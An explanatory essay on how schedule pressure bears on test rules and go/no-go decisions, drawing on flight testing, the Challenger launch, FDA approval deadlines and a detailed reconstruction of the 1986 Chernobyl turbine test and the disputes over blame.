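# Schedule Pressure and Departures from Test Rules: Chernobyl, Flight-Test Crashes and AI Release Decisions

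## How gated tests work and how deadlines bear on them

Schedule pressure is the push to proceed that comes from a date, a closing window or a rival, whether or not anyone gives an order. It matters most in work that is dangerous and uncertain, as many tests are. Engineers test reactors, aircraft and rockets because they do not fully know how these machines will behave, so they set limits in advance and decide at each stage whether to continue. Sometimes they do not keep to those limits, and people later ask whether a deadline contributed. People have asked this about the turbine test that preceded the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, and about fatal test flights by Airbus in 1994 and Gulfstream in 2011. They now ask it about AI companies, which run evaluations (tests of what a model can do, or how it behaves) while a release date approaches.

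### Testing in steps

A team that tests a dangerous machine has some model of it, whether a simulation, a calculation or experience with an older design. The model is least reliable far from familiar conditions, where the danger is usually greatest. So the team starts where it expects little trouble, compares its measurements with its predictions, and moves on only if the two agree. Flight testers call this the build-up approach. *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* (Jespersen, 2021), written by a Navy test pilot instructor, describes it as moving in increments from lower to higher perceived risk.

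In an invented example, a company wants to show that its energy-storage flywheel, which spins in a vacuum, can run at 20,000 revolutions per minute. The written plan, or test program, sets five steps, at 8,000, 12,000, 16,000, 18,000 and 20,000 revolutions per minute. It also sets the starting conditions (chamber pressure below 1 pascal, nobody in the hall) and the limits. The engineers expect vibration at the bearing to grow with the square of the speed, so from 0.5 millimetres per second at the first step they predict 1.1, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.1 at the others. A stop rule is a condition, fixed beforehand, under which the team must halt the test. In this test, the operator must cut the drive if vibration passes 4.0 millimetres per second. A gate is a point that work may not pass until the team has finished named tasks and someone with authority has approved. This program has a gate between 16,000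 and 18,000, where the analysts must compare all the readings with the predictions and the chief engineer must sign. Her decision whether to sign is the go/no-go decision.

At 12,000 the sensor reads 1.2, close enough to the model's prediction. At 16,000 it reads 3.0, but the model predicted 2.0. This is an anomaly, a result that the plan or the model did not predict. The stop rule has not tripped, and a team that watches only the limit will see a comfortable margin of 1.0. But if the vibration stays 50% higher than predicted, it will be 3.8 at 18,000 and 4.7 at 20,000, well past the limit. It could climb even faster, because the wheel may also be nearing a resonance, a speed at which vibration rises abruptly. After the reading at 16,000, the team no longer has good reason to trust the predictions for the two remaining steps.

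The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017), written by a body of test pilots and engineers after the Gulfstream crash, treats a mismatch with prediction as reason enough to stop a test, even if no limit has been exceeded. Any team member may call the halt, and must do so if they doubt the safety margin. The team needs to agree on terms in advance, because "abort" may mean ending one test point, while "terminate" may trigger a system that destroys the vehicle. For tests of elevated risk, the committee wants a board of senior people to make the final decision to proceed. It also wants gate reviews written into the test plan, with time set aside for them in the schedule, because a review without its own time looks like a delay whenever it is used. A separate procedure should recall the safety board when something unexpected happens.

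A test plan can still change. Jespersen advises teams to revisit the order of their tests as they learn, and gives the example of the T-6B, a training aircraft that rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. Trying larger control inputs first is safer in this aircraft, although starting with small ones sounds prudent. A small input makes the roll so slow that the nose drops while the aircraft is upside down, and the pilot comes out in a steep dive. A change to the plan is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault, but it should be made by someone with the authority to make it, for a technical reason, and after considering what the team would no longer learn.

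### Four ways a test regime gives way

Suppose it is Wednesday, and a customer is coming on Friday to see the flywheel at full speed. Finding the cause of the high reading would take a week.

The team can run a test outside its limits. The operator might start with the chamber at 5 pascals instead of 1 because the vacuum pump is slow, or let the vibration pass 4.0 because the wheel is nearly at speed. The team can also skip a gate, going to 18,000 on Wednesday afternoon while the analysts are still working on the morning's data. It can explain an anomaly away, for example by blaming a loose sensor mount because that sounds plausible, without checking the mount. Or it can delete tests from the plan, such as the step at 18,000, and go straight from 16,000 to the full 20,000.

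Some of these departures are easier to detect than others. If a run goes outside the limits, anyone can find this later by comparing the recording with the plan. A deleted test leaves no recording, and if the team amends the plan in the proper form, it breaks no rule. An anomaly explained away is harder still to judge, because sensors do have loose mounts and the explanation may be right. The team's mistake is to accept it without checking. One departure can also make another harder to detect. When the team deletes the step at 18,000, it loses the measurement that would have shown that the loose-mount explanation was false.

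### Deadlines without orders

Deadlines force some choices simply because time is limited, even on people who have no wish to cut corners. A program with ten tests left and time for seven must either miss its deadline or drop three, and the tests that everyone expects to pass seem the smallest loss. Likewise, if an analysis takes two days and the next run takes an hour, the run can always start before the analysis is finished unless somebody holds it back.

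The rest comes from how people judge evidence once they have begun. Plan-continuation bias is the tendency to continue with a plan after circumstances have changed enough to require a new one. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes described it for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, drawing on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents, and saw it in at least nine of them. At Burbank, California, in March 2000, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 descended through 1,000 feet above the airport more than 50 knots too fast and at over three times the desired descent rate. Company procedures called for a stable approach by that height. The captain continued the approach, and the plane touched down more than 40 knots above the target speed, then went through the fence at the end of the runway and across a street.

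Their explanation does not assume that pilots are reckless. Signs of trouble appear one at a time, and a busy crew has little attention to spare for putting them together. Breaking off the approach always uses time and fuel, while a crash is very unlikely on any one attempt, and people tend to accept a tiny chance of disaster to avoid a small, certain loss. Most bad approaches also end in a normal landing, so pilots who get away with one come to see the next as less risky. A test crew with a deadline is in much the same position, since stopping is certain to lose a day. The figure of nine in 19 deserves little weight, though, because the researchers chose flights that had ended in accidents. They could not measure how many crews press on and land safely, or how much the bias raises the risk.

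Over months or years, the same drift can spread through a whole organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing bad has happened yet. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned past the O-rings, rubber-like seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Earlier flights had also come back with damaged O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA put a formal launch constraint on the boosters in 1985, and that their project manager then waived it six times in a row. The officials at the top of the launch review didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

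Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that the NASA managers who waived launch constraints before the Challenger accident had followed the rules. She began her research assuming that they had broken a rule to keep a schedule, but changed her mind after studying over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. A launch constraint required an extra review before flight but did not forbid flight, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. Vaughan found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers saw O-ring damage and took it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage the next time. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written the analyses that supported the earlier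 ones.

In Vaughan's account, the schedule is mostly background. Budget cuts and a rising launch rate had made compromise between cost, schedule and safety routine for engineers and managers, so nobody had to demand it. The reviews did not correct this drift, partly because arguments that took a day at the lowest level had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Vaughan also gives evidence that haste is too simple an explanation. NASA often postponed launches, including Challenger's three times, and the booster engineers had earlier caused a two-month delay.

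Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of the book that came out of her study, objects that she turns choices into routine and leaves nobody responsible. He draws on an argument by Richard Feynman, the physicist who sat on the Commission, against the claim that the O-rings had a safety margin of three. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and those who treated it as evidence of a safety margin made a choice. Allinson adds that an evening on which engineers argued against a launch was hardly routine.

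He is not entirely fair to Vaughan's archival work. He allows that she may be right about what the rules required, and replies that people should sometimes break them. That is true, but it does not answer her finding that the rules had not been broken. He is more persuasive than Vaughan on responsibility. Explaining how a group came to accept damage does not show that accepting it was reasonable. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who fought hardest against the launch, had a similar complaint when Vaughan sent him her manuscript. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The drift can explain why a bad decision felt ordinary to the people who made it, but they are still responsible for it.

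Boisjoly's fight took place on a conference call the night before the launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. One NASA official said he was appalled by this advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During that time, one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended the launch. Lund later told the Commission that the burden of proof had been reversed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

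That reversal decides the outcome when evidence is thin. Under the usual rule a team goes ahead only if it can show that the risk is acceptably low, but under the reversed rule it goes ahead unless somebody can show that the risk is too high. Nobody had flown below 53 degrees, so nobody could show either, and the same facts would mean a no-go under the usual rule and a go under the reversed one. Feynman argued in the hearings that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, since five of them held on the day of the launch.

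A fixed date makes this reversal more likely, because the plan goes ahead unless someone objects, and the objector has to supply the proof. It is harder to say how much the date influenced the decision that night. Boisjoly believed that management was under heavy pressure to launch. Investigators reminded Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior manager on the call, of a NASA manager's remark that they would not be able to launch until April. Mason answered that such comments had made little difference to his own thinking.

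### Deadlines and drug approvals

Accidents in testing are too few and too varied for statistical analysis, but drug regulators make thousands of go/no-go decisions, and researchers can count the outcomes. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to formal review deadlines in exchange for fees from drug makers. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. The FDA found errors in the study's data, and KFF Health News reported the corrected figures in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The gap is large, but it rests on roughly 13 drugs in the first group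 and 11 in the second, and FDA economists have disputed whether it is robust.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for the effect where no formal deadline exists. They examined 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals from Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. They knew of no agency that judged its staff on year-end output, and the FDA's own reporting year closes in September. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. This estimate is fairly firm in the European data, but in the American data its standard error is half its size, which puts it near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

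The researchers tested some rival explanations. December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, so regulators were apparently not leaving the hard cases until last. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for a lax month either, since drugs whose filing date pointed to a December decision had no more adverse effects than the rest. In years when a larger share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs had worse safety outcomes. These results are consistent with reviewers rushing to finish work before a holiday, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed them at work. Adverse-effect reports are also a rough measure that rises with a drug's popularity, though the American results hold after controlling for this. Cohen and colleagues also suggest why haste would lead to approval rather than rejection: an approval counts immediately as output, while its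 harms may take years to appear.

### Grading the evidence

Even with thousands of decisions to compare, then, the step from "there was a deadline" to "the deadline did harm" takes an inference. With a single accident it is harder. Three grades keep the cases apart:

- Found: investigators with access to the records and the people concluded that schedule pressure contributed.
- Inferred: documents or testimony establish the pressure, but its effect on the decision is somebody's inference.
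- Alleged: somebody asserts that there was pressure, and neither documents nor an investigation bear it out.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Gulfstream accident, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), is the model for the top grade. The investigators listed schedule pressure, combined with weak technical oversight and safety management, among factors that "likely contributed to key errors". Even this finding is qualified by "likely" and treats the schedule as one factor among several. The call on the eve of the Challenger launch belongs in the middle grade because one participant testified to the pressure and another denied that it had influenced him.

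The grades measure only how well the evidence supports a role for the deadline, which can affect a test even when everyone follows the rules and can be absent when a team breaks one flagrantly. The top grade should be used sparingly because almost every test program has a deadline, including the great majority that end well, so anyone who looks for one before an accident will almost always find one. Investigators who know the outcome are prone to the same error when they choose witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the Challenger call, and by Vaughan's count the Commission's only witnesses among them were the seven who had opposed the launch.

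## The Chernobyl turbine test hour by hour

Judging what a deadline did at Chernobyl requires knowing what the crew did and in what order. The first official account, which Soviet experts presented to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in August 1986, got part of this wrong and blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised that account. The agency's safety advisers wrote the main text and attached two later Soviet reports, one by a state commission under Nikolai Shteynberg and the other by a group of reactor specialists under Armen Abagyan. These reports draw on the plant's logs and data recorders, but the main recording program stopped three times in the last hour, so parts of the sequence are reconstructions. In *How it was* (1991), Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations and the senior officer that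 night, gives the operators' side. He served four years in prison for the accident and had a strong motive to defend the crew, but the Shteynberg commission agrees with him on many of the details.

### What the test was for

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep water moving past it even when the plant loses power. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had diesel generators for this, but they needed time to start. The worst accident the designers planned for was a break in a large coolant pipe combined with a loss of grid power. To cover the gap before the diesels took over, the emergency cooling system had three fast-acting parts. Two used compressed gas to push water into the core. The third used electric feedwater pumps, powered by the generator of a turbine that had lost its steam but was still spinning. A heavy turbine takes a while to slow down, and its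 generator can supply some current during that time. The test was meant to find out whether the generator could supply enough current for long enough.

The chief designer proposed this use of the turbine in 1976, but Unit 4 went into operation in December 1983 before anyone had tried it there. The Shteynberg commission held that such a test should have been among the trials before start-up. Engineers first tried it at Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not sustain the required current for long enough, and they concluded that the system regulating its magnetic field needed improvement. They ran further tests with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the power still ran down too quickly in 1985, so the 1986 test was to try new voltage regulators. The load on the turbine had also grown, from one main circulating pump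 on each side of the reactor in 1982 and 1984 to two in 1985 and 1986.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives the planned reactor power for the 1986 test as 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), between a fifth and a third of the full 3,200 MW. (All reactor powers in this section are for heat, about a third of which the plant turned into electricity.) The crew would isolate the emergency cooling system so that it did not inject water during the test, then shut off the steam to turbine 8. Four of the eight main pumps would run on current from the slowing turbine, while the other four would stay on the outside supply and keep the reactor cool.

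The reactor did not have to be running. According to *Emergency Protection of the Reactor*, an account of the Vienna meeting, the Soviet experts said the crew kept it at power to have steam for restarting the turbine if the first attempt failed. The Shteynberg commission saw nothing wrong with the program's basic idea but found its safety measures weak. It rejected the description of the test as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to the reactor's main pumps and required the crew to interfere with protection systems.

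### Steam, xenon and the control rods

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor whose core, built of graphite blocks, was 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes ran through the graphite. They held the uranium fuel, and water boiled as it rose through them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other uranium atoms. The graphite slows these neutrons, which makes further splitting more likely. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or shrinking. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

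Because the graphite does most of the slowing, the water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer of them, and reactivity rises. More power makes more steam, which raises the power further. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient. Hotter fuel has the opposite effect because it captures more neutrons, and near full power this effect was strong enough to keep the reactor stable.

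The effect of steam also depended on the other neutron absorbers in the core. A new RBMK had about 240 additional absorbers in its fuel channels, and the staff removed them as the fuel burned up. By April 1986 Unit 4 had one left. Water therefore accounted for a larger share of the absorption, so replacing it with steam added more reactivity. A small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits, and a reactor is controllable because its chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons. If the added reactivity exceeds that fraction, the chain reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a second. With fuel as burned up as Unit 4's, replacing all the water with steam would have added four to five times that fraction in reactivity.

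Xenon has the opposite effect. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong neutron absorber. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon as fast as it forms. If the operators cut the power, fewer neutrons destroy the xenon, but the iodine produced at the higher power keeps decaying into more of it. The xenon builds up for some hours before it declines, which engineers call poisoning the core. To keep the reactor running through this period, the operators have to pull out control rods, which also absorb neutrons.

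The operating reactivity margin (ORM) measures how much absorbing capacity remains inserted in the reactor, in equivalent control rods. If all the partly inserted rods together absorb as much as 20 standard rods would, the ORM is 20. Unit 4 had 211 rods, and its normal margin at full power was 26 to 30. The operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with less than 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately. They understood this limit as a way to keep enough rods available to spread power evenly across so large a core. They did not know that a low margin also strengthened the effect of steam, or that it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

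That danger came from the design of the rods. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung a graphite section 4.5 metres long. When an operator pulled a rod fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came back down, the absorber entered at the top, but the graphite pushed water out at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower part of the core rose before the absorber arrived. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to travel the full distance.

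With many rods already partly inserted, the absorbers outweighed this effect. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations made after the accident in which an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity at an ORM of about 30. At 15 it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and at 7 it increased reactivity for the first eight. Engineers had discovered the fault in late 1983, during the first start-ups of Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it or explained it to the operators.

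### The day at half power

The crew began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and had halved it by 03:47. The margin over the next 24 hours followed the xenon:

| Time | Reactor power | ORM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | 31 |
| 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | about 1,600 MW | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | about 1,600 MW | 26 |
| Midnight | 760 MW | 24 |
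| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 8, calculated after the accident |

At 07:10 the computer's figure of 13.2 was below the shutdown limit of 15, but the reactor kept running. An operator noted in the log that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods from the automatic control system. Dyatlov argues that these brought the true margin to at least 15. The Shteynberg commission nevertheless counted a violation from about 07:00 to 13:30 and assumed that the staff, including senior staff, had committed it knowingly. The violation was of the operating procedures, not the test program, and the commission concluded that it played no part in the accident. It does show that the staff could treat the limit as open to interpretation when the computer's figure was doubtful.

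At 13:05 the crew disconnected turbine 7, and at 14:00 they isolated the emergency cooling system. The test program required this isolation, and the chief engineer had authorised it. The Kiev grid controller then asked the plant to postpone the test because, according to Dyatlov, another power station was late starting up and the grid needed the electricity. Unit 4 stayed at half power for nine more hours. The staff left the emergency cooling isolated throughout, which the program had not provided for. The IAEA's advisers considered this a sign of a poor attitude to safety but did not believe it affected the accident. No signal to start the system ever came, and Dyatlov points out that the explosion destroyed the reactor it would have cooled.

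The advisers attribute the crew's later difficulties partly to these hours at half power. The table only partly supports this. Had the test gone ahead in the afternoon, the crew would have started the last power reduction with a margin of about 17 rods. By 23:10 the xenon had passed its peak and the margin had recovered to 26, so on this measure the delay improved their position. But the margin is a single number for the whole core and does not show where the xenon was. Just before the test there was more xenon in the central parts of the core than at the edges, and the power had two peaks, one high in the core and one low. The long spell at half power may have contributed to this pattern, but when the commission wrote its report, nobody had calculated how the pattern developed after midnight. The delay also moved the test from the afternoon to the night shift.

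### From 700 to 200 MW

The crew resumed the power reduction at 23:10. The night shift took over at midnight, with the reactor at 760 MW and every reading normal. At 00:05 the power was 720 MW, close to the lowest level the program allowed. According to Dyatlov, the plan was now to take the electrical load off the turbine and keep the reactor at that power. Instead the crew kept reducing power. He says the cause was apparently a disagreement between the unit foreman and the foreman of the whole plant. The departure from the planned power therefore began with someone's decision, more than 20 minutes before anything went wrong with the reactor.

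At 00:28, with power at about 500 MW, the reactor engineer switched from an automatic control system that used detectors inside the core to one that used detectors around it. During the switch, power fell to about 30 MW, and the instrument that recorded neutron power showed zero for about five minutes. The cause remains unclear. The Shteynberg commission faults the engineer in one passage for failing to correct an imbalance in the new system fast enough, but says in another that the cause is unknown. Dyatlov told the IAEA that the control system had not worked properly.

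The crew raised the power again instead of letting the reactor shut down. Whether the rules allowed this depends on whether the fall to 30 MW counted as a shutdown. After a short shutdown from less than half power, the operating procedures permitted a restart only if the margin beforehand had been at least 30 rods. At midnight it had been 24, so after a shutdown the crew would have had to wait until the xenon had decayed. But if power fell to a level at which the reactor was still controllable, the procedures treated this as a partial reduction, and the crew could raise power again. The procedures defined a shutdown as a fall to zero without saying whether this meant the neutron reading, which had reached zero, or the heat output, which had not. This left the crew free to decide that the restart limit did not apply. Dyatlov maintains that the fall was a partial reduction. The commission found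 the rules and the recorded data too contradictory to reach a verdict.

Raising the power was hard because xenon was building up again, the channels held less steam and more neutron-absorbing water, and the graphite was cooling, all of which lowered reactivity. The operators compensated by withdrawing rods. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW, and they stopped there. The IAEA's advisers say that the staff could not get back to 700 MW and changed the test conditions on the spot to suit the power they had. Dyatlov says that they held the power at 200 MW because that was enough for the test. Both may be true. A power of 200 MW probably was enough for the electrical result, because the turbine's run-down depends mainly on how fast it is turning when the steam stops.

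No operating rule forbade running for long below 700 MW either. The IAEA had reported such a ban in 1986, but it relied on remarks by Soviet experts that turned out to be wrong. The procedures even told operators to go down to 200 or 300 MW after certain grid disturbances, and they set no limit on how long the reactor could stay there. So the crew departed from the test program without breaking a general limit on power. The advisers still judged the change severely, because the reactor was plainly not in the condition the program assumed. They thought the staff should have halted the test until somebody had evaluated the new conditions.

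The Soviet account of 1986 overstated the importance of several other changes the crew made in the same half hour. They disconnected turbine 8 from the grid to measure its vibration for a different test program. With both turbines off the grid, a protective circuit would have shut down the reactor when the second turbine's steam valves closed. The shift foreman blocked this circuit, as the rules allowed at such low power. The crew also left the automatic shutdown for low water in the steam drums, which separate steam from water, at the wrong setting. This broke a rule, but a second level of protection still worked. At 01:03 and 01:07 they switched on the seventh and eighth main pumps, as the program required. The flow through some pumps then exceeded the permitted limit.

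The fall in the margin was much more serious, and the crew had no gauge for it. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took at least five minutes, or up to 15 according to the IAEA. Dyatlov calls it useless while conditions were changing. An operator could also estimate the margin by reading the depth of each rod, correcting for the uneven scale and adding up the results, but could hardly do this while making hundreds of adjustments an hour. The advisers think the operator probably knew the margin was shrinking but did not know its value. Dyatlov concedes that the staff made a mistake in overlooking its fall below 15 rods.

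### Why 200 MW was more dangerous than 700

The Chernobyl reactor's designers had neither calculations nor experiments for its behaviour below half power. The plant's nuclear safety staff had measured its response to a rise in power when it was running near full power. They found that reactivity fell, so the rise would tend to correct itself. An operator could reasonably have seen this result as support for expecting more room for error at low power. Machines usually do have more room for error there, because they store less energy and are further from their limits, and the flywheel in the earlier example was safest at low speed.

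At low power, a small change in heat produces a large change in the volume of steam. At the pressure in an RBMK, steam takes up about 20 times as much room as the same mass of water. If steam and water move at the same speed, turning the first 1% of the water into steam fills about 17% of the channel. At full power, steam makes up an average of about 14% of the mass leaving the core and fills roughly three quarters of the space. Raising its share of the mass from 14% to 15% adds less than two percentage points to its share of the space. Since reactivity depends on how much water the steam displaces, the same extra heat had far more effect on reactivity at 200 MW than at full power. This effect now outweighed the stabilising effect of the hotter fuel, so a rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

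The water was also closer to boiling. In normal operation it entered the core at 270°C and left at 284°C. Feedwater returning from the turbines helped keep it cool at the inlet, and at low power there was much less feedwater. The commission puts the inlet temperature just before the test at only 3 degrees below boiling. A slight rise in power or fall in flow could therefore start boiling near the bottom of the core and fill the channels with steam from there upwards. Dyatlov disputes this and says the water was near boiling only at the pump inlets. The advisers thought the condition could have caused such an accident by itself.

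The crew also had less information about the core. The automatic system with detectors inside the core worked only above 10% of full power, or 320 MW. Below that, the crew relied on detectors around the sides, all at mid-height, which could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. This did little harm during the startup of a fresh reactor free of xenon, because the power was easy to predict. But on 26 April, with xenon concentrated in the middle, the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost as two separate reactors.

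Finally, low power had led the crew to withdraw the rods, which worsened everything else. With so few absorbers left in the core, the water mattered more, so steam had a stronger effect. Almost every rod was now at the top of its travel, with a column of water below its graphite section.

The Shteynberg commission called it paradoxical that the reactor was most dangerous at the lowest powers. It thought the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 MW, but said nobody had done the studies to confirm this. The commission also described how a crew could reach a similar state without a test. If the reactor was at full output with a permitted margin of 26 rods and the automatic system cut power sharply, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods in about an hour, with the reactor at 200 to 300 MW. Any attempt to shut down after that could have led to a similar accident.

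### The last minute

At 01:22:30 the plant's computer saved the state of the reactor on magnetic tape. Specialists at the Smolensk nuclear plant calculated the margin from this record only after the accident and got 8 rods. The Abagyan group gives 6 to 8, but the same data gave only 1.9 when the group used a standard curve for the distribution of power from top to bottom instead of the actual one. All these figures are far below 15 rods, the level below which the operating procedures required an immediate shutdown.

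The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew closed the steam valves of turbine 8. The four pumps it powered began to slow. Over the next 35 seconds, the total flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15%, and the amount of steam rose slightly. The commission found no sign that the power increased during this time, and nothing in the readings that required the operators to act. The crew had completed the run-down, which was the subject of the test program.

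At 01:23:40 the reactor engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he did so on the foreman's instructions, but the commission could not establish the reason. The rods started down. Three seconds later, alarms recorded that the power had passed 530 MW and was rising fast. After nine seconds an alarm showed high pressure in the space around the fuel channels, which meant that at least one had burst. The log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks, and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. Pressure from the broken channels had lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining pipes and jammed the rods about halfway. One crew member died at once and another within hours, and 28 people later died of acute radiation sickness.

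The rods are the most probable trigger. The Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet centre for reactor science, compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and a burst pipe, with the recorded data. Only the effect of the graphite sections was consistent with it. Computer models confirm that inserting the rods would have pushed the power towards the bottom of the core and raised it, but their estimates of the rise vary widely. In the Abagyan group's three models, the power rose to about 3.5, 9 and 80 times its starting value, and none of them reproduced the alarms after three seconds. The IAEA's advisers therefore regard the rods as only probably decisive, with some contribution from steam as the pumps slowed.

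If the advisers are right, the crew had lost the ability to shut the reactor down safely some time before the test began. The circuit that the foreman blocked would have dropped the same rods at 01:23:04, and the advisers think this might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier. The commission judged that, with the margin so low, using the emergency shutdown at any time from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. The crew's last good chance to stop was therefore probably just after the power collapsed at 00:28, before they pulled out the rods to bring it back.

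## Whether haste and rule-breaking caused the Chernobyl accident

When the power collapsed at 00:28, the crew could have let the reactor shut down. Instead, they raised the power again and ran the test. People have given three explanations for that choice and the explosion that followed. Soviet officials said in 1986 that the operators had broken the rules. The IAEA's safety advisers at first accepted this, but in 1992 they put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on Soviet supervision of nuclear plants. Dyatlov blamed the design alone. None of these accounts centers on a deadline, but each bears on whether the crew were in a hurry.

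### Three accounts of the blame

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) gave the first account in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1. INSAG wrote it in the week after the Soviet delegation spoke in Vienna, and blamed a "series of wilful violations of procedure" combined with the reactor's behaviour at low power. There is a good argument for this view. Reactors of the same design had run for a total of more than 100 years without such an explosion, and Unit 4 had the best record among them. The difference on 26 April was the state the crew had brought the reactor into, and they had seen several signs of trouble while doing so.

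The word "wilful" depends heavily on two further claims, both since rejected. The first was that the operator began the test despite having a computer printout showing that the operating reactivity margin was half the permitted minimum, but nobody calculated that margin until after the accident. The second was that the crew switched off an automatic shutdown just before the test so that they could repeat the test if necessary. They had actually blocked the shutdown circuit 40 minutes before the test for the vibration measurements, as the rules allowed.

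The delegation also failed to mention the fault in the control rods, although some Soviet specialists had already identified it. Five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who headed a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the design of the core had caused it, not the operators' actions. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. The institute was the scientific manager of the RBMK project, and Aleksandrov chaired two meetings in June 1986 on the causes of the accident. The Shteynberg commission found that these meetings reduced the causes to staff errors, which led to the one-sided account presented in Vienna. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect at an international conference in 1987.

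INSAG-7, the second report by the IAEA's advisers, gave most weight to the physical characteristics that made the reactor unstable. It also blamed the control rods, a weak regulator and operating procedures based on too little safety analysis. It dropped several charges against the operators, but its harshest criticism was of how the crew had changed the test: "Most reprehensibly, unapproved changes in the test procedure were deliberately made on the spot".

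This criticism holds even if the crew did not know about the rods or the effect of steam. They had reason enough to stop because nobody had considered a run at 200 MW with the core full of xenon and almost every rod raised. The advisers add that raising so many rods would have weakened an emergency shutdown even if the designers had made no mistake. A rod at the edge of the core absorbs few neutrons until it has travelled some way in.

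Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected even this reduced share of the blame. Four years earlier he had called the design the sole reason for the accident. Soviet rules required designers to provide a warning signal when a reactor neared a dangerous limit and an automatic shutdown when it got there, but they provided neither for the margin. Dyatlov's best argument is that either the margin was vital to safety and the designers broke the rules by leaving an operator to monitor it without a gauge, or it was not vital and the crew's failure to watch it was a minor lapse.

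The Shteynberg commission agreed with him about the missing signals. It found that the unit's design violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations in force at the time it was drawn up. One of these articles required the designers to list any violations and have the regulator authorise them, but they listed none. These design violations, made years before the test, are the best-documented rule-breaking at Chernobyl.

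Dyatlov's argument about the margin is persuasive, but it does not show that the design was the only cause. Every RBMK had the same faulty rods, yet most of the reactors were not in a state where pressing the shutdown button would destroy them. He argues that the crew contributed little to that state. The margin had fallen to 8 rods when the minimum was 15, so he holds the crew responsible for the loss of seven. By his figures, losing 25 rods of margin increased the reactivity that steam could add by 0.5%. Losing seven would therefore have increased it by 0.14%, when it already stood at 2.5 to 3%. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how losing those seven rods changed the emergency shutdown, which went from reducing reactivity weakly to increasing it at first.

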